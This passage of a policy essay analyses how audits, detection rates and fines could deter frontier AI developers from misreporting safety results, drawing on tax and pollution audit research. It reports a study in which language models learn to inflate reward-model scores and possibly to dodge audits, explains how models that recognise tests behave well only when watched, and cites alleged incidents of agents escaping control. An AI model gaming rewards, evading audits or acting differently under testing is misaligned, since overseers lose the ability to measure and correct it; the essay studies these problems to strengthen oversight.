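A developer would have the same opportunity if the same auditor came every six months with the same questions. Varying the date helps only a little if the questions stay the same, so an authority would also need to change which records it opens and which tests it repeats. The extra pollution inspections in Gujarat failed for a different reason, because they found few extreme polluters.

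### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

In Becker's argument, the audit chance and the penalty are interchangeable if their product stays the same. Few field experiments can test this, because governments rarely let researchers assign fines at random. The Uruguayan letters varied both numbers, and neither mattered. In laboratory games that Bérgolo and colleagues review, students declared more income when audits became more likely or penalties rose, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts, and usually less than $10 was at stake.

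In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues tested this question on AI models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Developers often train a language model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model gradually learns to write answers that score higher than they deserve, for instance by stating invented details confidently. Wang and colleagues treated the undeserved part of the score like a firm's gain from deceiving its regulator.

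In their audits, a more reliable judge replaced the score on a random share of answers, and the model was fined if the original score was inflated by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit chance from 2% to 20% and adjusted the fine so that the chance multiplied by the fine always equaled 1. The table shows how often other AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training, and how much of its gain in score was undeserved.

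| Audit chance | Fine | Judges preferred the trained model | Undeserved share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

Frequent mild audits produced better answers than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in the audit chance added about four percentage points to the first measure. On the second measure, which is closer to misreporting, a 2% chance with a heavy fine did as well as a 5% chance with a moderate one. (The audits trained the model on this measure directly, which is why the researchers relied on the first.)

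They also tried a targeted audit, which checked any answer that the main reward model rated much higher than a second reward model did. It was about as effective per audit as random selection. Under the targeted rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may be a sign that the model was learning to avoid audits. The comparison with random audits did not show whether this was due to chance.

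All this is weak evidence about companies. The models were tiny by current standards, with one to two billion parameters. They were also not given the audit chance or the size of the fine, and could learn about them only by being fined. A training run scored about 307,000 answers, so even at a 2% chance the model was audited about 6,000 times. A developer might be audited once or twice a year, and would learn the penalty by reading the law.

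Part of the result may also come from how training works. A rare, very large fine changes the model sharply on the basis of a few answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of the poor performance to this. A company's board, by contrast, doesn't rewrite its whole strategy in proportion to the last fine. The researchers make no claim about real regulators.

There is a better reason to prefer certainty with a few large firms. If an authority oversaw six developers and each had a 2% chance of being audited each year, it would carry out an audit about once every eight years. Until then, nobody would know whether its auditors were competent or whether courts would uphold its heavy fine.

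### What large companies do

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned audits to large corporations, so the closest evidence comes from companies' tax records. These records show that corporations respond to audits, but in a more calculating way than the small firms in Uruguay.

Plumley and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hoopes, Mescall and Pitman, which found that doubling the audit rate raises corporations' effective tax rates by 7%. A company that paid 20% of its profit in tax would then pay about 21.4%. Hoopes, Mescall and Pitman also surveyed corporate tax executives and found that many keep track of past audit rates, so large companies do notice when the chance of an audit rises.

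The same attention to the chance of an audit can work against the authority. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) used IRS records to follow corporations after an audit. The corporations gradually became more aggressive about reducing their tax for a few years, then sharply cut back, whereas individuals in the British and American studies became more careful after an audit. The corporate pattern is consistent with companies thinking another audit is unlikely for a while, then growing cautious as the next one approaches.

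Neither corporate study is an experiment, and the IRS has reasons for choosing the companies it audits. Aggressive tax planning is also often legal, so a company may do more of it after an audit because the auditors examined a doubtful practice and allowed it. The company would then be responding to what it learned about the rules, not to a new estimate of its chance of being audited. This would also be a problem for a safety regulator. If an auditor accepts a developer's narrow reading of what counts as a serious incident, the developer has a strong reason to keep using that reading for later incidents.

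The results that depend on opportunity and calculation seem most likely to apply to frontier developers. Large companies have at least as many ways to adapt as the Indonesian officials who hired their relatives or the Chilean vendors who froze their fish. A developer facing more audits could mislead without making false statements, by running fewer tests whose results it would have to disclose or by discussing bad news in meetings that leave no record. Developers may also treat their reports as opening bids, as Minnesota's high earners did. A developer that expects a dispute with its auditor might start by classifying every borderline incident as minor.

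The fear of audits that worked so well in Uruguay is the effect least likely to carry over to a company, though it might still influence the individual executives who sign the reports. An authority that hoped to deter frontier developers with an occasional dramatic audit would be relying on that fear.

If companies relax after an audit because they expect a quiet period, a weekly draw for unannounced visits would give them no reason to expect one. Companies could still use what they learned from watching the auditors work, including which records the auditors never asked to see.

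## Can auditors find what was left out or misstated?

How much a company gains from studying its auditors depends on the detection probability, d. An auditor who misses most violations deters few of them, underestimates the error rate and passes records that should fail. Checking all six developers doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor can miss the same kind of violation at each.

### How much the IRS's examiners miss

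The IRS tries to estimate what the examiners in its research audits miss, using a method called detection controlled estimation. It compares examiners who audited similar returns, works out what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raises the overall results to that level.

Suppose three examiners each audit 20 similar cafés. The first finds an average of $6,000 in unreported income per café, the second $4,000 and the third $2,000. If none of them had an unusually honest or dishonest set of cafés, the differences must come from the examiners. The overall average is $4,000. The corrected estimate is $6,000, the average if the best examiner had audited every café, so the three together found about two thirds of that amount.

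According to GAO, the correction raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, so examiners had found about 52% of the missing money. For sole proprietors, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion, so examiners had found a little over 40%. These are shares of money, not of violations, so they are only a rough guide to d. Still, the examiners missed about half the money even though they were trained, had legal powers and were asking about matters such as a plumber's income, which are simpler than the behaviour of an AI model.

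The correction can't account for what even the best examiner misses. If every café had a second till that none of the three examiners noticed, the corrected estimate would leave out that money too. The estimate can also be too high, because an examiner who wrongly rejects honest claims will look unusually skilled. IRS officials told GAO they didn't know whether the method over- or underestimates the missing tax. The IRS had not studied why examiners miss so much, and officials in the division that employs the examiners were unfamiliar with the method.

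A safety regulator could estimate d more directly by having two teams search the same files without consulting each other. Suppose the first team finds 20 incidents that a developer should have reported, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so its d is about two thirds, and the true total is about 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five incidents remain unfound. This assumes that what one team misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If neither team reads chat messages, the estimate will leave out incidents that staff discussed only there.

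### What the richest taxpayers hide

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pooled research audits of 105,167 taxpayers for 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people in most income groups had left out 4% to 5% of their true income, but they found less than 1% missing among the richest 0.01%.

To test whether the richest were more honest, the team, which included IRS staff, looked at people who had disclosed hidden offshore accounts during special enforcement campaigns between 2009 and 2012. The very rich were heavily overrepresented in this group, and random audits had rarely detected offshore evasion even where it occurred.

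The audits also missed much of the income hidden in private businesses whose profits are taxable on the owners' returns. Examiners who audited an owner usually didn't check whether the business had reported its income properly. When the IRS audited a small random sample of S corporations, one type of such business, it found that about 20% of net income was unreported. That was five times as much underreporting as the individual audits had detected in businesses of this general kind.

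When Guyton and colleagues add estimates for both kinds of evasion to the audit results, total unreported income rises by only 11% to 29%. The share attributed to the top 1% of earners rises far more, from 11.4% to between about 20% and 44%.

That range is wide because it depends on disputed assumptions about how much the audits missed. An earlier version, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), estimated that unreported income rose from 7% of true income in the bottom half to more than 20% in the top 1%. Sophisticated evasion that audits missed made up six percentage points of the top figure. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter disputed the estimates and argued that less of the hidden income belonged to the richest. Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the paper's five authors, defended their finding that the research audits substantially understate evasion at the top. The 2025 version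 acknowledges that the IRS's correction leaves a lot of uncertainty about whose income is missing. The finding about offshore accounts is firmer because it comes from people who admitted to having them.

Guyton and colleagues stress that the problem came from how the IRS carried out these audits at the time and is not inherent to random selection. They explain the pattern by adding one option to Allingham and Sandmo's model. A taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, for example to an adviser who sets up a shell company, to make evasion harder to detect. This is worth doing for people who have a lot to hide and are likely to be audited.

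Suppose a taxpayer would lose $1 million if caught hiding income, and an audit would normally find the income 80% of the time. For $50,000, an adviser can hide it well enough that an audit would find it only 10% of the time. If the IRS audits 1% of such taxpayers, the adviser's help cuts the expected loss from $8,000 to $1,000, which isn't worth the fee. If the IRS audits 10% of them, the help cuts the expected loss from $80,000 to $10,000, so the taxpayer pays the fee. Ten times as many audits would then raise the chance of catching this taxpayer only from 0.8% to 1%.

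A frontier developer that expects an audit every year has an even stronger reason to spend money on concealment. For instance, it could have outside lawyers run its internal investigations and then claim that the findings are legally privileged.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors sometimes find a violation and leave it out. In Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and could switch the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight violations. Many of their false readings were just under the limit.

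The researchers then changed the system for a random part of a group of 473 plants over two years:

- The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The later Gujarat experiment that doubled inspections, and so raised p, did not significantly reduce average emissions. This suggests that an authority with untrustworthy auditors should reform them before paying for more audits.

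The experiment has two limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the changes largely together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Experts can also honestly disagree about how to interpret the same safety evidence, while engineers measuring one chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings.

AI audit rules include little of the Gujarat reforms. Developers hire their own auditors under both the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord. The closest provisions are the bill's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result and its ad hoc assessments, which could serve as back-checks. But officials wouldn't have to order those assessments regularly or at random.

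Random back-checks would be the easiest feature to add, since they work even if developers keep choosing their auditors. If a second auditor rechecked a random one in ten findings, there would be a 65% chance of rechecking at least one of ten falsified findings. A bonus for accuracy would be harder to design, because it would work only for findings with a right answer.

### Gaming the schedule and the sample

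Even an honest auditor sees only what the company reports at the time of the check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that exploits this. Every six months, for 12 rounds, the firm reports a rate, such as the share of decisions that meet some standard. In the rounds the auditor checks, it knows the true rate and flags any difference too large to be due to chance. The table shows how several of the firm's tactics fared.

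| What the firm does | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds five percentage points every time | Checks every third round | Flags it at the first check |
| Adds five points only in rounds it knows are unchecked | Checks on a published schedule | Never flags it |
| Adds five points without knowing the schedule | Checks four random rounds, kept secret | Always flags it |
| Reports the best of five defensible calculations | Checks every third round | Usually flags it at the first check |
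| Adds five points and cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 | Checks every third round | Never flags it |
| Adds five points and cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 | Also flags samples of fewer than 500 | Flags it at the first check |

A smaller sample protects the firm because it increases the difference that chance could explain. For a reported rate r and a sample of n cases, the auditor allows a margin of

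1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

When r is 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 for 100. An auditor can therefore detect a five-point exaggeration with 1,000 cases but not with 100, even by checking every round. A minimum sample size solves this problem, but it also flags firms that honestly have few cases.

Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor who checks every remaining round after seeing a suspicious gap. When the firm always exaggerated, this left half as much exaggeration in unchecked rounds as checking every third round did. It made no difference when the firm knew the dates of the routine checks and reported honestly on them, because the auditor never saw a gap.

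The secret schedule did well partly because the simulated firm exaggerated so often. If a firm tried to guess the four audit dates, reported honestly on those and exaggerated in the other eight rounds, it would avoid being caught only if it guessed all four correctly, a one in 495 chance. If it exaggerated in just one of the 12 rounds, it would avoid being caught two times out of three.

The results follow from the rules of the simulation, and Burnat and Davidson make no claims about how real firms behave. The simulation also makes the auditor's job easier, because the auditor always learns the true rate in a checked round. It still shows that a regulator should keep the dates secret and fix the minimum sample and the method of calculation before a developer sees its results.

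### An outsider with access corrects a self-report

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

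An auditor who only compared the public sentence with the company's figures would have passed it, since 1.97 is less than two. The number mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for AI-driven acceleration as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

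METR had deeper access than in its earlier reviews. Its May review could expose weak reasoning. In it, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, and objected, among other things, to the small sample and framing of a staff survey. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report using only the company's internal version, and called their review relatively lightweight.

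METR staff spent eleven weeks on the acceleration review and held about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

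Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that an outsider disagreed with the company, but they can't check most of the reasons. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of METR's work, as the engineers in Gujarat did, without the evidence becoming public.

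This is the clearest example so far of an outsider with access improving on an AI developer's own account, but it is weak evidence that auditors could catch a developer set on deceiving them. Anthropic invited METR in, and Anthropic's staff handed over a document in which they had written their doubts, neither of which a dishonest company would probably do.

### Models that behave differently in tests

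Auditors of AI can run fresh tests instead of relying on a developer's files, but AI models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it, a problem tax examiners don't have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The developer may know no more about this than the auditor does, so an honest self-report and the audit that confirms it can be wrong in the same way.

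Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary sessions. If the model can't tell tests from real use, an auditor who runs 149 test sessions has a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If the model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the auditor needs 1,497 sessions for the same chance. If it recognizes every test and always behaves well in them, the auditor won't see the misbehaviour however many sessions they run.

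Unannounced visits don't keep a model from recognizing a test, because the test's content gives it away. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by randomly sampling transcripts of real use, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. But those transcripts would show only what users happened to ask for, which may not include the dangerous requests that tests are designed to try.

### Missing evidence, misread evidence and disputed forecasts

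Some violations leave no evidence in the records an auditor can see. Most examiners could not find the offshore accounts in the records available to them, and an auditor could not find a safety warning that staff discussed only in person. In such cases, the auditor needs an outside source, such as a former employee or the victim of an incident.

In other cases the evidence is in the file but the auditor doesn't understand it, which financial auditors count as part of non-sampling risk. The gap between the IRS's best and average examiners partly reflects this problem. Specialists, more time and a second team can all reduce it. An auditor of an AI developer may also need help from the staff who produced the records, and those staff may have an interest in how the auditor interprets them.

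No record can settle a forecast when experts disagree. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its own team was not unanimous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Two developers in the same position could therefore honestly report different figures. An auditor can still compare documents to check whether a developer published the range its own staff believed and the assumptions behind it. This kind of comparison revealed the difference between Anthropic's two versions.

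To catch a misstatement, an auditor has to have the evidence, understand it and be able to show that the report was wrong. Suppose the evidence is in the available records 60% of the time. The auditor recognizes it in half of those cases, and in half of the cases where the auditor recognizes it, other experts agree that the report was wrong. Then

d = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

A regulator that audits every developer every year would catch 15% of such misstatements in the year they occur. The table shows the chance of catching a violation, p × d, for this and other combinations of p and d.

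| Audit probability (p) | d = 0.9 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.15 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every developer) | 90% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 30% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 12% | 3% | 1% |

An authority that audits one developer in five, with a 90% chance of detecting a misreport in each audit, catches more misreporting than one that audits every developer with a 15% chance. A developer that weighs only expected money will misreport unless the penalty is almost seven times the gain when the chance of being caught is 15%, or 20 times the gain when it is 5%.

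Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to, because evidence that is missing from the records this year will probably be missing next year too. If each yearly audit had an independent 15% chance of catching a continuing misstatement, five audits would catch it 56% of the time. If the evidence is permanently missing in 40% of cases, and each audit's average chance of catching a misstatement is still 15%, five audits catch only 46% of such misstatements, and further audits can never raise the total above 60%.

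## Are the penalties for AI developers large enough?

The fines in American AI laws are far too small to deter a developer from telling a lie that would speed up the release of a leading model, even if auditors were certain to catch the lie. The European Union can impose much larger fines, but those may also be too small if its officials miss most misstatements.

### The maximum fines

Under SB 53's penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote in full, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same cap applies whether the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The clause sets no fine for smaller developers.

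California and New York, the two states with published caps on penalties, both started with higher ones. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million. New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Hochul pressed for lower limits, and the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the resulting stakes "modest".

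| Law | Maximum fine for a false or missing report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

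The table omits Illinois because the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the audit duty in SB 315 but gives no penalty figure.

The European limit comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers intentional and negligent breaches, as well as false or incomplete answers to the European Commission's requests for information. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Under the House of Representatives bill, a developer breaks the ban on false statements only if it "knowingly" gives inaccurate information or a false impression. That ban applies to the public report on each new model, but not to incident notices or the confidential summaries of risks inside the company.

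### A $500 million lie

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue has a new model that would add $10 million a day to its profits. A safety test reveals a problem that would take 50 days to fix. The developer can release the model on time and gain $500 million by leaving the result out of its report. Assume that it cares only about expected profit, and that if an auditor catches it, it keeps the gain but must immediately pay the maximum fine.

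The table shows the lowest chance of being caught, p × d, at which each fine would deter this developer.

| Fine | Amount | Lowest chance that deters |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Daily fine under the FRONTIER Act for a year | $365 million | No chance is high enough |
| 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act | $1.5 billion | 33% |
| 10% of turnover (hypothetical) | $5 billion | 10% |

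A single $1 million fine takes away 0.2% of the gain. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the daily fine would have to run for 500 days to match the gain. The developer could stop the daily fine by correcting the report as soon as an auditor found the omission. If it did so after two months, the fines would total about $60 million.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough only if the Commission is fairly likely to find misreports. If it checked the developer every year and had a 60% chance of finding the omission, the expected fine would be $900 million, well above the gain. If the chance were only the 15% calculated earlier, the expected fine would be $225 million, less than half the gain. The Commission would then need a fine of $3.3 billion, or 6.7% of turnover, to deter the omission.

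Delay weakens a fine further. If appeals took five years and the company used a discount rate of 15% a year, a $1.5 billion fine would be equivalent to a fine of about $750 million paid on the day it decided to lie. The chance of being caught needed to deter lying would double, to 67%.

Small fines may still work for duties that are cheap to perform and easy to check. If a developer could save $200,000 by not writing a required report, and officials were certain to notice, a $1 million fine would be more than enough. The American caps therefore deter missing reports better than false ones, unless the developer is withholding a report because of what it would reveal.

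### How many violations make up one lie

A cap on the penalty per violation limits the total penalty only if the authority can't count many violations. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case where the count would matter. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that committed it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then released three models, among them GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers.

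The fines could total at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. Neither amount would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53, and says it assessed the recent models under a different framework of its own. The Midas Project replies that the other framework doesn't cover loss of control. This kind of breach should be among the easiest to establish, because the dispute is about whether a published document contains something.

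Consumer laws have smaller caps per violation but can produce larger totals, since a company may deceive many people. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI in a suit about harm to ChatGPT users. The state's attorney general said the penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). A total of $1 billion would require at least 100,000 violations. A safety report that misleads one state office might count as a single violation, however dangerous the model is.

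SB 53's uniform cap also gives developers a reason to hide breaches. A developer that admits breaking its own framework might pay $1 million, while one that lies about the breach and gets caught might pay $2 million. If an admission always leads to the full fine, lying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one half.

### Why legislators cannot simply raise the fines

Becker advised making up for rare detection with heavy punishment. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the fine for the $500 million lie would have to be $50 billion, the developer's entire revenue for a year. Few companies could pay that. A developer that expects to go bankrupt unless it releases its model also has little reason to fear any fine.

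Limited assets matter even more when a developer lies to hide a risk of catastrophe. Suppose the developer is worth $200 billion, and the problem it hid has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, ten times the gain from lying. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million. It would still expect to profit from releasing the model, even if a court were certain to hold it liable for all the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a strong reason to punish the false report itself before any disaster, while the company can still pay.

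Courts also expect a fine to be in proportion to the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and his only offence was failing to report it. The US Supreme Court ruled that taking all of it would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. A developer could make a similar argument against a multibillion-dollar fine for a false report that led to no harm, although hiding a dangerous test result is much more serious than carrying undeclared cash.

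SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider proportionality, so the maximum is a poor guide to the fine a developer should expect. If the Commission usually fined companies 0.9% of turnover, the developer in the example would expect a fine of $450 million, and no amount of auditing would deter it.

A fine is less likely when it is unclear what counts as a false statement, especially because the FRONTIER Act has the same good-faith exception as SB 53. For example, a developer that scored its model's refusals less cautiously than OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra could probably find an expert to defend that choice.

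The 15% chance of detection already allows for disagreement among experts. If courts also found proof that the developer knew its claim was false in only half of the cases auditors detected, the chance of a fine would fall to 7.5%. The fine needed to deter the $500 million lie would then double to $6.7 billion, more than 13% of the developer's turnover.

Legislators could reduce this doubt without raising any fine by requiring developers to report the facts behind each judgement, such as the number of test runs, how many the model refused and how the refusals were scored. A court can far more easily decide whether a developer left out 300 test runs than whether "low risk" was a reasonable description.

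### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws instead of SB 53. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes that law's language as intentionally broad. The second lets officials act against a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public.

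Pho reported that the state had already judged the break-in to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. This may explain why Bonta turned to older laws. His case is still partly about what OpenAI told the public. The complaint alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

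Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. The court has not yet ruled.

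The state is also seeking civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law caps at $2,500 per violation. A court would have to find 200,000 violations to reach the $500 million in the example. The surrender of profits could therefore matter more, because it grows with the gain and doesn't depend on the number of violations.

Taking back the profit isn't enough to deter a lie, however, unless detection is certain. A developer that gained $500 million and had a 50% chance of being caught would still expect to make $250 million on average, so the authority also needs to impose a fine. If the developer had to surrender its gain and pay the EU's maximum fine, it would lose $2 billion in total, and a 25% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

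The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly responded to subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegations are accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to learn what happened at a developer, and an auditor with weaker powers would probably do worse.

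The FRONTIER Act would remove SB 53's fines but probably leave room for suits like this one. It would stop states from enforcing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for AI developers, but would preserve generally applicable laws that don't target those developers. Both of the laws on Bonta's title page seem to fit that description.

### Withdrawal orders, shareholders, executives and customers

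An order to withdraw a model can cost more than a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, then for 90 days with a final order, which the Secretary could renew. For the model that earns an extra $10 million a day, a 135-day suspension would cost the developer $1.35 billion. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million a day.

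The Secretary could issue such an order only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to lift it once the danger had passed. A false report about a moderately risky model would not justify an order. The EU's powers are less restricted, since Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when that is necessary and appropriate. But withdrawing a model also hurts customers who depend on it, so officials may hesitate to use withdrawal as a punishment.

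Companies with listed shares, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, can also be sued by their investors. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and investors buy a tenth of its shares while a false safety report is keeping the price up. If the truth cuts the price by 4%, those investors lose $2 billion. In most American cases of this kind, they would have to show that the false statement mattered to investors and that the company made it knowingly or recklessly.

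The standard is stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, which can be liable for an important misstatement in its registration documents even if the mistake was innocent. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reported in June that OpenAI was expected to file for such a sale within weeks. Securities law could then punish a false safety claim that the company repeated to investors. It is less useful against a hidden danger that has little effect on profits, because investors may have lost nothing when the truth comes out.

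Executives can be easier to deter than the companies they run because they can lose their own money and freedom. Suppose an executive would earn a $2 million bonus for releasing the model on time, but would lose $20 million in future income if an auditor exposed the lie. A 10% chance of being caught would deter the executive but not the company. This works only if investigators can show who knew about the omitted result, and a company can make that harder by spreading the decision across several teams.

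The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to the state's residents, which the Attorney General attributes to reckless and wilful conduct. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences of up to ten years for people who wilfully break a suspension order, but its fines for false reports would apply to the developer. An existing federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly lie to the government about an important fact. That law would presumably cover the confidential reports that developers would have to send to the Commerce Department, which would fill part of the gap in the bill's own ban on false statements.

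Customers might punish a dishonest developer even without a legal penalty. If the developer in the example lost 1% of its sales for a year, its revenue would fall by $500 million, although its profit would fall by less. But customers can react only to lies they learn about, and many may care more about a model's abilities than about the accuracy of its safety report. They may also leave a developer that honestly reports a dangerous test result. That risk gives the developer another reason to hide the result. It also means that the penalty for lying includes only the customers the developer would lose beyond those it would have lost by reporting honestly.

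## Can sampling work with only a few developers?

A regulator can't cut back much on audits if fines are weak. If fines are large enough, choosing at random which of six developers to audit can deter misreporting as well as it would with millions of developers. But with only six, random audits can't show how common misreporting is, and they save little money.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that there are five to ten frontier developers in the United States, while *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) estimates roughly five. Six companies signed the White House accord, so six is a reasonable number to calculate with.

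### Deterrence, measurement and cost with six firms

Suppose a regulator tosses a coin for each of the six developers every year and audits those that get heads, so each developer's audit probability is 0.5. The deterrence condition, p × d × F ≥ G, doesn't include the number of companies, so a developer that weighs only expected money responds to this lottery the same way however many developers are in it.

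However, a small population can make the outcome of a lottery easier to guess. Solan and Zhao (2023), in *When (not) to publicize inspection results*, note that when an inspector's resources are limited, inspecting one party more means inspecting the others less. If a regulator can audit exactly three of six developers a year, then once three have been audited, the other three know they won't be audited until at least January. A taxpayer among millions can't infer this from a neighbour's audit. Tossing a separate coin for each developer avoids this problem, but the number of audits then varies, and in about one year in nine the regulator would have to carry out five or six.

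Having only a few developers weakens measurement much more. Suppose auditors never miss a violation, and the regulator picks three of the six developers at random and finds all three honest. The table shows how often this would happen if some of the six were misreporting.

| Developers misreporting | Chance that all three audits are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 or more | 0% |

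The regulator could therefore find no violations while a third of the industry was misreporting. Three clean audits would be even weaker evidence in an industry of 6,000 firms, where they would occur 30% of the time if a third of the firms were misreporting. But a regulator of 6,000 firms can keep drawing until it has a useful sample, whereas a regulator of six soon runs out of firms and has to audit all of them to rule out a single violator.

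Even six clean audits provide little evidence about how likely developers are to misreport in general. If each developer had a 39% chance of misreporting in a given year, all six would still report honestly in about one year out of twenty.

Sampling also saves less when there are only a few developers. A tax agency that audits 0.3% of returns would have to do more than 300 times as many audits to check every return. If auditing an AI developer costs $5 million, auditing three of six developers costs $15 million and auditing all six costs $30 million.

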